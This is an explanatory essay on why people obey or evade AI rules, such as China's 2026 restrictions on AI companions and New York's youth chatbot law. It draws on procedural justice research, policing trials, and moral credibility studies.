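# When AI rules go against public opinion: legitimacy, compliance and the design of regulation

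## What do legitimacy and compliance mean, and how can an AI rule fail?

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) limit what companies may build and sell, and so often limit what people can use. Some take away a product that people value. Others rest on a judgement about danger that many people do not share. Whether such rules work depends partly on why people obey the law, which psychologists and political scientists have long studied.

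On 15 July 2026, new national rules took effect in China against AI services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". The same day, two large chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, dropped their AI companions, meaning chatbots designed or used for a continuing emotional relationship. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes a postgraduate student, Li, who at one point talked to her companion for more than five hours a day. She said she could understand the regulatory realities but not the blunt shutdown, and looked for a replacement on other platforms. Other users protested online. When does a rule like this achieve its purpose even though the people who lose by it think it is wrong, and when does it fail?

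### The basic terms

Compliance means doing what a rule requires, for whatever reason. A driver who puts down her phone because she sees a patrol car complies, and so does a driver who never picked one up. The definition deliberately leaves out motive. Yuval Feldman's chapter *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* explains that people often obey for several reasons at once, and that an outsider can rarely tell which of them led to compliance.

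Perceived legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to make a rule and that people ought to obey it, whether or not they like it. For example, a driver may think the speed limit on her street is absurdly low but keep to it because she believes the council is entitled to set it. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, distinguish this sense of obligation from the obedience that is supposed to follow. Their data, from interviews with about 23,000 people in 18 African countries, cover the sense of obligation, measured by whether people felt they should defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. Studies in this field commonly rely on such data, which call for some caution because people can tell an interviewer they would obey without having to give anything up.

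Normative legitimacy is an authority's actual moral right to rule, as distinct from people's belief in that right. A residents' association might vote almost unanimously to keep one family out of the shared garden because of its religion. Nearly everyone would accept the decision, but the association would have no right to make it. Levi and her colleagues make much the same point about governments, which have often won popular support for morally dubious laws. A rule can also be fully justified even though most of the people under it reject it. So people's obedience to a rule is not evidence that the rule is good.

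Procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority makes and applies a decision. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divide it into fair decision making, where people get a say and the official is neutral, and fair treatment, where the official shows respect and has motives that people can trust. For example, a woman who contests a parking ticket receives procedural justice if the clerk hears her out, applies the same rule as to everyone else and explains it politely, even if she loses. Levi and her colleagues treat procedural justice as one of two sources of perceived legitimacy, the other being a government that people consider trustworthy.

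### Why people obey

People keep to rules for four broad reasons. They fear the penalty. They agree with the rule, and would mostly behave that way without it. They feel a duty to the authority that made it, which is perceived legitimacy at work. And they care what the people around them will think. Researchers divide the motives up in different ways, but these four are enough for a simple model, in which a person complies when

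*B* < (*p* × *F*) + *M* + *D* + *S*

Here *B* is the benefit of breaking the rule, *p* is the probability of detection and *F* is the penalty. *M*, *D* and *S* are the weights the person gives to moral agreement, duty and social pressure. The product *p* × *F* is deterrence, which is the part that requires inspectors.

Compliance depends on different terms for different laws. Nobody gains much by driving on the wrong side of the road, as Tyler and Mentovich point out, so *B* is close to zero and the rule hardly needs enforcing. Most people have no wish to murder anyone, and compliance with the law against murder depends almost entirely on *M*. Compliance is harder to secure when a rule forbids something that people enjoy and do not think wrong. In Tyler and Mentovich's example, smoking, the argument for legal limits became far more persuasive once people recognised that smoke harms bystanders,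 since many think a person may risk her own health but not other people's.

By that logic, a rule that keeps adults from AI companions for their own good starts badly, with a large *B* and a small *M*. Limits on access to a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, are usually justified by danger to third parties. These limits should have a larger *M* if people believe the danger is real.

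Invented numbers show how the terms trade off. Suppose a chatbot user gains 20 from breaking a rule and faces a 2% chance of a penalty of 100, such as losing an account she values. Deterrence contributes 0.02 × 100 = 2, so she complies only if her other motives add up to more than 18. If agreement, duty and social pressure contribute 5, 8 and 6, the total is 21 and she complies. If she then learns that officials consulted nobody like her, and her sense of duty drops from 8 to 3, the total falls to 16 and she breaks the rule.

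To get her to comply again by deterrence alone, the authority has to raise the expected penalty from 2 to more than 6. It can either catch more than 6% of rule-breakers or raise the penalty above 300. Both give the same expected penalty, but catching more people would probably deter her more, because research reviewed in Feldman's chapter finds that people respond more to the chance of detection than to the severity of the punishment. When the conversations are private, though, raising the chance of detection is also harder than raising the penalty.

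A company is in a very different position. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it gains 200 from ignoring the rule. The chance of detection is 60%, because its product is public and an inspector can open an account and test it. With a penalty of 1,000, deterrence contributes 600, which is enough for the company to comply when *M*, *D* and *S* are all zero. It would comply even if its managers thought the rule outrageous, as long as their objections weighed less than 400.

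Legislators seem to have drawn the same conclusion. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law in October 2026 against a dozen categories of "unsafe" chatbot features for minors. The law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), puts the duties on the chatbot's operator. From 1 January 2027, the state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to take the profits and order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. Tyler and Mentovich similarly expected that, for food rules, threats aimed at producers would probably work better than threats aimed at eaters, and that people would probably see them as more legitimate.

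Penalties on that scale can also lead to over-compliance, which means removing more than the rule requires, usually to avoid legal risk. For example, New York's list of unsafe features includes "flattery or sycophancy", and it is hard to say exactly where friendliness ends and flattery begins. A company that cannot tell may remove friendly features that its users value and legislators did not vote to ban.

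The model has a serious flaw: it treats the terms as independent when they affect each other. Feldman's chapter recounts an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which daycare centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. One reading is that the fine turned an obligation into a price. Tyler and Mentovich draw the broader lesson that surveillance can weaken the motives that made it unnecessary. In the numbers above, raising detection from 2% to 5% adds 3 to the right-hand side. If the extra monitoring also reduces duty by 4, compliance falls even though the authority has paid for inspectors.

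The softer terms can also be negative. *Trustworthy Government* (Levi, 2022) describes how Americans' responses to masks and vaccines split along party lines during the COVID-19 pandemic, with each party's supporters having their own norms. If a person's friends regard a rule as an imposition, she may lose some standing with them by following it, in which case *S* counts against compliance.

### Quasi-voluntary compliance

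The political scientist Margaret Levi, in *Why We Need a New Theory of Government*, calls compliance quasi-voluntary when it is "motivated by a willingness to cooperate but backed by coercion". Tax is the standard case. Most people will pay without resisting if they trust the authority, and they trust it mainly because they believe that it holds everyone else to the same duty and that they get something in return.

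Levi (1996) writes in *A State of Trust* that people who are willing to do their share do not want to be "suckers". Coercion therefore reassures them that others will contribute too, as well as frightening those who are unwilling. This reassurance broke down in Australia in the 1970s, when workers had tax withheld from their pay while the well-off could easily evade it. The visible evasion undermined compliance and set off tax revolts. To repair the damage, Prime Minister Robert Hawke held what Levi describes as almost a small constitutional convention, where government and citizens renegotiated the tax system.

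In the inequality, *p* affects compliance both through deterrence and by changing what people think everyone else is doing. The user in the example complied by a margin of 1, so seeing a few others get round the rule without consequence may be enough to make her do the same, and others may then see her do it. Companies face a similar pressure because a firm that removes a popular feature while a rival quietly keeps it will lose customers to the rival. The benefit of cheating therefore grows with the number of firms that cheat.

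Levi's other condition is harder for AI rules to meet. Taxpayers get roads and hospitals in return for their taxes. Someone who loses an AI companion gets protection from a dependence she may not think she has, so she may feel she gets nothing in return. A rule against a dangerous use of a frontier model does protect her from other people's misuse, but she has to take that on trust because she can't see a catastrophe that didn't happen.

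### Four ways to fail

**Evasion** is continuing the forbidden conduct while escaping the rule's checks. A fifteen-year-old evades the rule if her older brother passes the age check for her. Much therefore depends on age assurance, any method of checking or estimating a user's age. New York's act requires methods that reasonably guard against circumvention. Until more detailed regulations take effect, it lets a company accept a user's own word about her age only when she says she is a minor.

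**Displacement** is moving to another product or supplier that the rule does not reach or does not control. One of the women Sixth Tone interviewed had modelled a Doubao companion on her former boyfriend, and after the shutdown she paid to make another on a different platform. It never felt the same, so displacement can happen without fully replacing what the user lost. The extreme case is moving to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. When a user runs one at home, there is no operator for an inspector to visit, and *p* falls to almost zero.

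A rule that displaces users to another product can still partly succeed if that product is less absorbing, or if switching is enough trouble that most people give up. But it may leave users worse off than before if they end up somewhere with fewer safeguards.

**Political reversal** can happen even when everyone obeys a rule. People who dislike the rule may vote accordingly, until a legislature repeals it or a new government stops enforcing it. High compliance in the first year is therefore weak evidence that a rule will last. The bargaining in Australia was a mild reversal, in which the government kept the tax system but had to reopen its terms.

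The last kind of failure is **loss of respect for other laws**. Unlike *M*, which is tied to a particular rule, *D* is tied largely to the authority, so people carry it from one rule to the next. The user whose sense of duty fell from 8 to 3 may still be at 3 when the same government asks her to do something unrelated. Tyler and Mentovich warn that forcing people to give up gratifying behaviour risks undermining the legitimacy of legal authority. This failure is also the hardest of the four to trace to its cause, since the damage may appear years later, mixed with people's other reasons for distrusting a government.

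### Public, users and companies

Claims that "people" support or oppose an AI rule usually conflate the general public, affected users and companies. Most of the general public loses nothing under a restriction on AI companions or frontier models, but its opinion matters because elections can lead to the rule being reversed. Affected users lose a product or feature, and their choices determine how much evasion and displacement occur. Companies have to carry out the rule. Their compliance depends mainly on inspection and penalties, although they can also lobby against the rule or leave the market.

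Strong support in one group is a poor guide to behaviour in another. Levi's work on military service describes how, in both world wars, English-speaking Canadians volunteered in high numbers and French-speaking Canadians almost not at all, so a national average would have described neither group. Many French speakers questioned whether the federal government had the right to make them serve, and thought it had broken its promises on bilingual education.

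New York's act threatens the operator with heavy penalties but sets none for a teenager who gets past the age check, so for her *p* × *F* is zero. Her reasons to stay out are the trouble of beating the check, which reduces *B*, and any agreement with the rule, sense of duty or social pressure she feels. The act also affects adults, because an operator has to establish that a user is not a minor before offering the restricted features. It makes some allowance for adults who resent this by requiring operators to provide more than one way to prove age, including at least one that either doesn't require government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the company.

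## Do people obey more when an authority treats them fairly?

In the inequality above, *D* stands for the duty a person feels towards the authority behind a rule. The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued since the 1980s that authorities can raise *D* by treating people fairly. If he is right, regulators can raise it even among people who dislike a rule. For example, no rule on AI companions will satisfy both a worried parent and a devoted user, but a regulator can give both a fair hearing.

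### Tyler's theory

Tyler's theory is that when an authority treats people fairly, they come to see it as legitimate, which makes them more likely to obey it even when they dislike its decisions. The woman who contested her parking ticket and lost would therefore be more likely to park legally afterwards if the clerk gave her a fair hearing.

Tyler (2007), in *Does the American Public Accept the Rule of Law?*, explains why each of the four elements of procedural justice matters to people. One element is voice, the chance to state one's case before the decision. People want it partly because it may change the result, but a hearing may also make them feel less powerless. *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, a thesis that draws on several randomised experiments, found that fair treatment had its effect through people's sense of their own power, not their sense of social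 identity.

Neutrality means deciding on the facts and applying rules consistently. Someone who loses a case often can't tell whether the decision was correct, but she may be able to tell whether the official bent the rule for somebody else. Neutrality also reassures Levi's quasi-voluntary taxpayer, who will pay her share if others pay theirs. Respect covers politeness and regard for a person's rights, and someone who is denied it concludes that she doesn't count for much. Trustworthy motives matter because outsiders can't check how officials use their discretion. People therefore look for signs of good intentions, which Tyler thinks officials give when they listen and then explain their decision in a way that shows they understood what people need.

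Tyler built the case for the theory on interviews in Chicago, reported in his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*. He interviewed 1,575 residents by telephone in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke six everyday laws, including laws against speeding, littering, drunk driving and shoplifting. He also asked how wrong they thought each offence was, how likely they thought they were to get caught, and how far they supported the authorities and felt obliged to obey them. People's own moral views predicted their behaviour best. Perceived legitimacy also predicted it, even after he allowed for morality and fear of punishment, while the perceived risk of getting caught added little.

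Tyler interviewed people twice, so he could compare their views of the police and courts before and after they dealt with them during the year. That is better evidence than a single survey provides. But he did not randomly assign people to fair or unfair officers, and he relied on their own reports of how often they broke the law.

Later research on courts led Tyler to the bolder claim that people's acceptance of a decision depends more on how fair they think the procedure was than on whether they won. That may be true of people whose own case was heard in court, but it is less clear for people who learn from the news that a legislature has banned something they like.

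### Fair procedure among people who disagree

In *Governing amid Diversity* (1994), Tyler tested the theory on national lawmaking with two experiments and a survey. In the first experiment, interviewers telephoned 502 adults in the San Francisco Bay area and described a congressional committee considering federal aid for hospitals that allow abortions. They randomly varied whether the committee represented all points of view or came mostly from one side, whether it held hearings open to everyone or met behind closed doors, and whether it recommended ending the aid or allowing it. Interviewers had already asked for each person's own opinion, so Tyler knew whether the recommendation matched it. The second experiment used the same design with another 502 people, but the issue was job training for Black Americans.

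Both a balanced committee and open hearings made people more willing to vote for a candidate who supported the committee's decision. Neither effect was significantly weaker among people who disliked the decision. Tyler concluded that fair procedure cushions politicians when they make an unpopular choice.

However, fair procedure only modestly offsets the effect of an unwelcome decision. Agreement with the decision accounted for about five times as much of the variation in people's voting intentions as balance and openness did together in the abortion experiment, and about twice as much in the job-training experiment. Tyler writes that the influence of procedure "should not be exaggerated". People also give up nothing by saying they might vote for a hypothetical candidate, but they do when they obey an unwelcome rule.

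The survey comes closer to *D*. Tyler asked the people in the second experiment what they thought of Congress in general and whether they felt obliged to obey its laws. With the other beliefs in the analysis held constant, a one standard deviation stronger belief that Congress was neutral went with a felt obligation 0.26 standard deviations higher. This figure, the standardised coefficient, was only 0.04 for the belief that Congress's decisions favoured people like oneself, too small to distinguish from zero. So people's sense of duty seems to have depended on whether they thought Congress was neutral, and hardly at all on whether they thought it favoured people like them.

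In the same survey, people who thought that ordinary citizens had a say in Congress felt slightly *less* obliged to obey (a coefficient of −0.10), which the theory does not predict. One unexpected coefficient from one region is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a public consultation will by itself make people feel bound by the result.

Tyler also found no significant differences in how people of different races, sexes, ages, incomes, education levels and ideologies weighed these elements when judging whether a procedure was fair. This matters because a fair process can't bridge a disagreement if each side has its own idea of fairness. But he mentions an earlier study, by Kenneth Rasinski in 1987, in which conservatives tied fairness to merit and liberals tied it to equality.

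### The policing trials

Researchers and police ran the first randomised field trial of the theory in Queensland, Australia, between December 2009 and June 2010. CrimeSolutions' *Queensland (Australia) Community Engagement Trial (QCET)* describes how police set up 60 roadblocks where drivers had to take a breath test. At 30 of them, officers followed their usual procedure, which took less than 20 seconds. At the other 30, officers used a longer script in which they told drivers the stop was random, explained their concern about drink-driving, asked for suggestions and thanked people for their time.

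*Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, 2013), which Tyler co-wrote, found that drivers who heard the longer script thought the police were fairer, more respectful and more legitimate. The effects on behaviour were much smaller. *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports a difference of 0.18 standard deviations in satisfaction and 0.07 in compliance. The difference in compliance would move a driver from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

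The trial counted drivers as compliant if they said they had done what the officer told them. With six to ten officers present, most drivers presumably obeyed, which left little room for improvement. The trial is therefore weak evidence of what drivers do when the police are absent. Drivers who heard the script were also more likely to say that the stop had changed their views on drink-driving (18% against 15%), but the questionnaire didn't record the direction of the change.

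Only 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire, and the response rate was slightly lower at the scripted roadblocks. If some drivers threw the form away because the longer stop annoyed them, the results would look better than they should. A later analysis found that the results would hold even with a moderate bias of this kind.

A Scottish attempt to reproduce the trial failed. MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, matched the country's 20 road policing units into ten pairs and randomly chose one unit in each pair for the experiment. During a road safety campaign over Christmas 2013, officers in the chosen units covered key messages at every stop and gave drivers a leaflet explaining the campaign. Drivers' ratings of how fairly the police had treated them fell by 0.04 points in those units over the campaign and rose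 by 0.14 in the others. Satisfaction showed the same pattern. Both differences were significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, and fewer than 7% of drivers replied. Perceived legitimacy did not change detectably.

Part of the explanation is that Scottish officers already talked to drivers, and every question about the stop got positive answers from at least 80% of drivers. The Queensland script replaced an abrupt 20-second routine, but the Scottish one interrupted conversations that were going well. MacQueen and Bradford suspect that the Scottish script made officers sound bureaucratic or simply held people up.

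MacQueen and Bradford later interviewed the officers in nine groups and found that many had misunderstood the purpose of the trial, which reached them as an instruction from above (*Where did it all go wrong?*, 2016). The trial asked officers to show drivers procedural justice, but the government had just merged eight regional forces into one, and officers felt that their own organisation had treated them unfairly. Some left out parts of what the researchers had asked for, and their resentment may have affected how they dealt with drivers.

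The most ambitious trial, *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022), measured both crime and opinion on 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers paired 28 officers with similar backgrounds, then gave one randomly chosen officer in each pair 40 hours of training in fair treatment and the other half a day of training in ordinary tactics. For nine months, the officers trained in fair treatment patrolled a randomly chosen half of the streets.

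The training changed how officers behaved. Observers who rode along, without knowing which officers had taken the full course, saw the trained officers listen more and show much less disrespect. The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests. Recorded crime on their streets was 14% lower than it would otherwise have been, judging by the comparison streets, and residents were less likely to say that police harassed people or used too much force. But residents did not come to see the police as more procedurally just or more legitimate.

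So crime fell without the increase in legitimacy that was supposed to cause the fall. Untrained officers still did about half of the policing on these streets, which may have weakened any effect on residents' opinions. The drop in crime is uncertain, because officers who make fewer arrests may also record fewer incidents. But the drop was larger than average in Cambridge, where police made few arrests anyway. Calls from the public about crime also fell by 9%, though this could be due to chance. Weisburd and colleagues concluded that their results did not support the full causal sequence, in which fair treatment increases legitimacy and legitimacy increases compliance.

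Pooling the trials produces a similar puzzle. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarises a systematic review of 40 evaluations of police training. Among people who dealt with the trained officers, the odds of complying and cooperating were 1.62 times as high, which would raise a 50% rate to about 62%. The odds ratio for perceived legitimacy was similar, at 1.58, but it came from only seven evaluations and was not statistically significant. The review therefore doesn't rule out an effect on legitimacy, but it gives better support to the link between fair treatment and compliance than to Tyler's view that legitimacy explains that link.

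Newer work has focused on whether institutions can teach fairness. *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors* (Canales, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested whether training in fair treatment can improve the decisions of employees such as police officers. This training comes before the first step in Tyler's account, since an authority has to behave fairly before anyone can respond to its fairness.

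How fair treatment produces compliance affects whether the compliance lasts. If it works through legitimacy, people should feel a stronger sense of duty after the encounter and act on it even when nobody is watching. If it only makes people more cooperative with a polite officer, the effect ends when the officer leaves. Rules about private conversations with a chatbot need the lasting effect, because people would have to follow them unobserved.

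### Nagin and Telep's objection

In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep (2020) accept that people who report fair treatment by the police also tend to see them as legitimate and obey the law. They doubt that fair treatment causes the legitimacy or the obedience. They argue that a lifetime of influences, including family, neighbourhood and history, shapes how people judge both the fairness and the legitimacy of the police, and that one or two meetings with an officer can't do much to change those judgements. A man who grew up trusting the police may remember a traffic stop as courteous, while a neighbour who grew up distrusting them may remember the same treatment as insulting.

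Tyler's own experiments offer some evidence that perceived fairness depends at least partly on legitimacy. People who already thought well of Congress judged the imaginary committee's procedure to be fairer, even though everyone heard a description drawn from the same set.

Tyler read Nagin and Telep's 2017 critique as a complaint that nobody had run the right randomised experiment. Nagin and Telep replied that their objection was substantive. In their view, laws against theft and violence have an enduring legitimacy that doesn't depend on how the police behave, so fairer policing can add little. They still think the police should treat people fairly, because fair treatment is valuable in itself.

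Defenders can point to experiments in which the researchers decided how fair the procedure was, so respondents' upbringing could not have determined it. Fairness still made a difference in Tyler's two experiments and in those in the *Black box* thesis. Tyler (2015), in a review with Phillip Goff and Robert MacCoun, also argues that the research gives authorities a clear guide to building public trust.

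These replies show that fair procedure can change what people think, at least for a while, but not that it changes how often they break the law months later. *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* examined the order of events among young offenders and concluded that it remains unclear whether police fairness builds legitimacy in that group. The evidence so far favors Nagin and Telep on lasting compliance, and Tyler on how people feel just after an authority has dealt with them.

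Their doubts about theft and violence don't apply straightforwardly to AI. Almost everyone agrees that robbery is wrong, but many users see nothing wrong with an AI companion. In principle, a sense of duty could therefore have more effect on whether people comply with AI rules.

In *Procedure–content interaction in attitudes to law*, Gur and Jackson asked 1,603 Americans how often they had shoplifted, dumped rubbish illegally, bought goods they thought might be stolen or made a false insurance claim. A felt duty to obey the law predicted compliance better among people who also thought these acts wrong. The two motives seem to strengthen each other, so the simple sum *M* + *D* in the inequality probably overstates what duty can achieve with a user who thinks a rule is silly. The evidence is limited, because 82% of respondents admitted to no offences and few people defend shoplifting. But if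 the pattern holds more widely, fair procedure is a poor substitute for moral credibility, a law's reputation for forbidding what people themselves think wrong.

### Accepting bad decisions

If the theory is entirely right, an authority could get people to put up with a bad decision by treating them well. Robert MacCoun, the psychologist who co-wrote the 2015 review, called procedural fairness a double-edged sword in 2005 for this reason. People who judge a decision by how the authority treated them may stop asking whether the decision was good, and officials can learn to treat people well without making better decisions.

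In Tyler's experiments, support rose when interviewers told people that the committee had held hearings where everyone could present their views. It rose even though the interviewers did not say that the committee had listened or that any witness had changed its mind. A cynical regulator might conclude that it could settle the text of a rule on AI companions, open a consultation afterwards and still gain some support.

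One defence of the theory is that people will resent a sham, which would damage the trust in motives that the theory relies on, but this only holds if they discover the sham. That is harder for a chatbot user, who can see almost nothing of how a regulator handled her comment, than for a defendant, who can watch the judge's face while her lawyer speaks.

Even sincerely fair treatment does not show that a rule is justified. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* points out that research on how police should treat people does not settle when police may use force, a question that requires principles of substantive justice. Similarly, treating people courteously does not establish whether a government should stop adults from using AI companions. If the rule is unjustified, fair procedure makes matters worse in one respect, because it makes people who might have got the rule changed less likely to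 object.

### From the roadside to a notice on a screen

In most of these studies, a person met an official, and proposals to apply the theory elsewhere tend to involve such meetings too. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement*, a 2025 review, recommends the same four elements to wardens who encounter people in protected areas. But someone who loses an AI companion because of a rule usually gets a notice from a company that did not make the rule and may have lobbied against it.

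The Scottish leaflet is the closest thing in the trials to such a notice. Ratings were worse overall in the experimental units, but drivers who remembered the leaflet were more positive than those who did not, with 89% agreeing that the officer was doing the right thing, against 60%. However, only 20 drivers had forgotten it, and a bad mood may have made them more likely to forget. The trial also combined the leaflet with the list of messages, so it can't show the effect of the leaflet alone. It provides little evidence that a written explanation helps and no good evidence that it does harm.

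The Scottish officers themselves may be a better guide, because they stood between the people who designed the policy and the people who experienced it, as an AI company does when it carries out a regulation. A company that resents a rule can meet its exact requirements and still send users a curt message blaming the government. Regulators who want companies to treat users fairly may therefore have to treat the companies fairly first. They can do that in person, through meetings and inspections, so this part of AI regulation most resembles the settings Tyler studied.

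People also find it harder to judge an authority's motives when they don't know who the authority is. Users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o were objecting to a company's decision, but a user who reads that a feature was removed "for safety reasons" may not know whether a legislator, a lawyer or an accountant was responsible. If she suspects the company wanted to save money, being told the change is for her own good will probably irritate her.

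Neutrality should be easier to show on a screen than the other elements of fair treatment. A regulator can publish the rule, the reasons for it and the list of products it covers, and users can check whether a rival app has kept the feature they lost. In Tyler's survey, neutrality was also the element most closely tied to how obligated people felt to obey. Users need a voice before the decision is made, since a comment box under a shutdown notice can't influence it. Respect depends on details such as the wording of the notice and how much warning people get. Li, the Chinese student, objected to the bluntness of the shutdown.

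There may be plenty of room to improve these notices, because an unexplained message that a feature is no longer available is more like the 20-second stop in Queensland, where a few extra sentences helped, than the friendly conversation in Scotland. But those sentences mostly improved people's opinion of the encounter. In the inequality, a small increase in duty changes the behaviour only of people who were already close to complying, and someone who talks to her companion for five hours a day is probably not one of them. A considerate notice might therefore cut angry complaints a good deal but hardly reduce the number of people looking for a substitute. A company could test this by randomly varying the notice among its users and counting how many in each group complain, try to get round the restriction or cancel their accounts.

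## What happens when a law departs from what people think is right?

A regulator can hold open hearings and still forbid something most people consider harmless. The hearings may raise *D*, the duty people feel towards the regulator, but they do little to raise *M*, their moral agreement with the rule. Some researchers think that *M* matters more than *D*, and that a law people find wrong can weaken respect for laws nobody objects to.

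### The moral credibility thesis

In *The Utility of Desert* (1997), the criminal law professor Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley argued that most people obey the criminal law because they want to do the right thing and care what the people around them think, and much less because they fear punishment. Lawmakers can draw on those motives only if their laws have a reputation for condemning what the community condemns.

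Tyler's theory concerns how officials make and apply rules, while Robinson and Darley's concerns what the rules forbid and how severely courts punish people who break them. A judge who listens patiently to a man before sentencing him to life in prison for stealing a shopping trolley does well by Tyler's standard but very badly by theirs.

Bowers and Robinson (2012), in *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice*, describe several ways moral credibility helps the law. A conviction shames someone only if his neighbours trust the courts to convict people who did something bad. Courts also need witnesses to come forward and jurors to follow instructions, and people are less willing to do either for a system they think unjust.

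People also give a credible law the benefit of the doubt, which matters most when the conduct is new. Few people have a settled view on whether a chatbot should be allowed to tell a lonely man that it missed him. If he thinks the law usually forbids things for good reason, he may take a ban as a sign of a danger he hadn't noticed, but he will probably assume the ban is silly if the last few struck him that way.

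Leniency can damage the law's credibility as much as harshness can, since people lose respect for courts that let off someone they think is guilty. Moral credibility also depends on what the community believes, and the community may be wrong. Bowers and Robinson accept that people in the Jim Crow South could think racist laws just. Moral credibility therefore doesn't prove that a law is good, just as perceived legitimacy doesn't prove that an authority is.

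Surveys give the simplest evidence that people are less likely to obey a law they think is wrong. Bowers and Robinson summarise a survey of 176 adults in Evanston, Illinois, published by Herbert Jacob in 1980. Of those who thought the speed limit of 55 miles an hour was right, 62% obeyed it, compared with 10% of those who thought it was wrong. For the law against marijuana, the figures were 85% and 36%. Part of the gap may arise because behaviour shapes opinion, since someone who enjoys driving fast has a motive to decide that the limit is silly. Agreement also didn't ensure compliance, as 38% of the people who approved of the speed limit broke it.

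Tyler's own interviews in Chicago support the same conclusion. Bowers and Robinson quote the weights he gave to the influences on compliance: 0.33 for personal morality, 0.11 for legitimacy and 0.02 for deterrence.

### Where fairness and justice conflict

Fair procedure and just results usually go together, but not always. Police suspected Larry Eyler of killing a series of young gay men, and a search of his vehicle produced conclusive proof. The court excluded the evidence because the search was unlawful, and Eyler went free and killed again. Melvin Ignatow lied at his murder trial and was acquitted. The new owners of his house later found film of the crime, but the rule against double jeopardy barred prosecutors from trying him for the murder again.

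Bowers and Robinson use both cases to show how a rule that protects fairness can reduce the law's moral credibility. They still see a reason to keep such rules, because when a court follows them despite such injustice, people can be confident that it will follow them in ordinary cases too. But they suggest looking for ways to protect fairness without causing injustice, such as disciplining officers who search unlawfully and letting the jury see the evidence they found.

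Whether moral credibility or legitimacy should come first depends on the offence. Most people would not commit murder even if they despised the police, so moral credibility accounts for most compliance with the law against it. Minor public-order offences carry little moral weight, and Bowers and Robinson think the state has to rely on legitimacy to get people to obey laws against them. If a legal system could have only one of the two, they would choose moral credibility. A person tempted to do something can ask herself whether it is wrong, whereas legitimacy affects her only if she also thinks about the institution behind the law.

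Tyler and Darley had earlier reached the opposite conclusion. They preferred legitimacy because it lets officials make unpopular decisions that people will still obey. Bowers and Robinson reply that this is dangerous because the unpopular decision may be a bad one. They would rather the public kept checking each law against its own sense of what is right.

Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, offer some evidence for Tyler's side. In a national survey of Americans, the perceived fairness of court procedures was more strongly related to the courts' legitimacy than the belief that courts find the truth or punish justly. But they were explaining legitimacy, not whether people obey the law. Moral agreement may influence behaviour more than fair procedure does, even if fair procedure matters more to people's opinion of the courts.

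It would be a mistake to assume that fair procedure will secure compliance with most AI rules. Bowers and Robinson's argument seems to imply that it should, because most AI rules resemble regulatory offences more than murder, but people morally object to some of these rules. A driver has no moral view on which side of the street she may park on, so a fair council can easily win her cooperation. Someone who thinks a ban on her AI companion is an insult morally objects to the rule. Gur and Jackson found that duty predicts compliance best among people who also think the conduct is wrong, which suggests that fairness will do less to make her comply.

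### Does one bad law weaken respect for others?

If people judge the law's credibility as a whole, one unjust law should make them more willing to break unrelated ones. In *Flouting the Law*, Nadler (2005) calls this the flouting thesis and tests it in three experiments.

In the first study, 98 undergraduates read six newspaper stories, three of them about laws. Half the students read versions that made the laws look unjust, including a proposal to let landlords search tenants' homes without a warrant. The other half read versions that stressed the laws' benefits. Then, in what seemed to be a separate study, the students estimated how likely they were to do eight illegal things, such as speeding or copying software.

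Students who had read about unjust laws gave higher estimates, by 0.41 standard deviations, which puts the average student in that group at about the 66th percentile of the other group. When each behaviour was tested separately, though, only copying software showed a difference at the usual 5% level. The study also measured only students' predictions of their own behaviour, made shortly after they read the stories.

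In Nadler's other two experiments, mock jurors first read about David Cash, an 18-year-old who walked away while his friend was attacking a seven-year-old girl, whom the friend then murdered. Some read that Cash went to prison for a year, and others that he received no punishment. They then judged a homeless man who had plainly stolen a shopping trolley and who, under a "three strikes" law, would get life in prison. The judge's instructions required them to apply the law whatever they felt, so Nadler counted a vote to acquit as disobedience.

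Among 228 students, the ending of the Cash story made no overall difference. After the unjust ending, 43% voted to acquit, compared with 41% after the just one. Women followed the predicted pattern and men showed the opposite one, but Nadler looked for that split only after finding no overall effect.

A more varied online sample of 149 adults did behave as predicted, acquitting 39% of the time after reading about an unjust outcome and 16% after reading about a just one. A third group, who read nothing about Cash, acquitted 24% of the time, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. So it is unclear whether injustice made people less obedient or justice made them more so. Many people would also think life imprisonment for stealing a trolley unjust in itself, and jurors who had just been thinking about whether Cash got what he deserved may have asked the same question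 about the homeless man.

In *Moral spillovers*, Mullen and Nadler (2008) measured real misbehaviour on a small scale. Students read about the trial of a doctor accused of performing an illegal late-term abortion. A week earlier, the researchers had established that some of the students supported abortion rights as a matter of strong moral conviction. Each student used a pen that the researchers had secretly numbered in ultraviolet ink so that they could tell who took theirs.

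When the jury in the story found the doctor guilty, 25% of the students with strong convictions took their pens, compared with 4% of the others. When the jury acquitted him, the figures were 0% and 15%. These percentages rest on very few pens, since the reported statistics imply that three of 12 students with strong convictions and one of 28 others took a pen after a guilty verdict. The thesis also gives no reason why students without strong convictions should have taken more pens after an acquittal.

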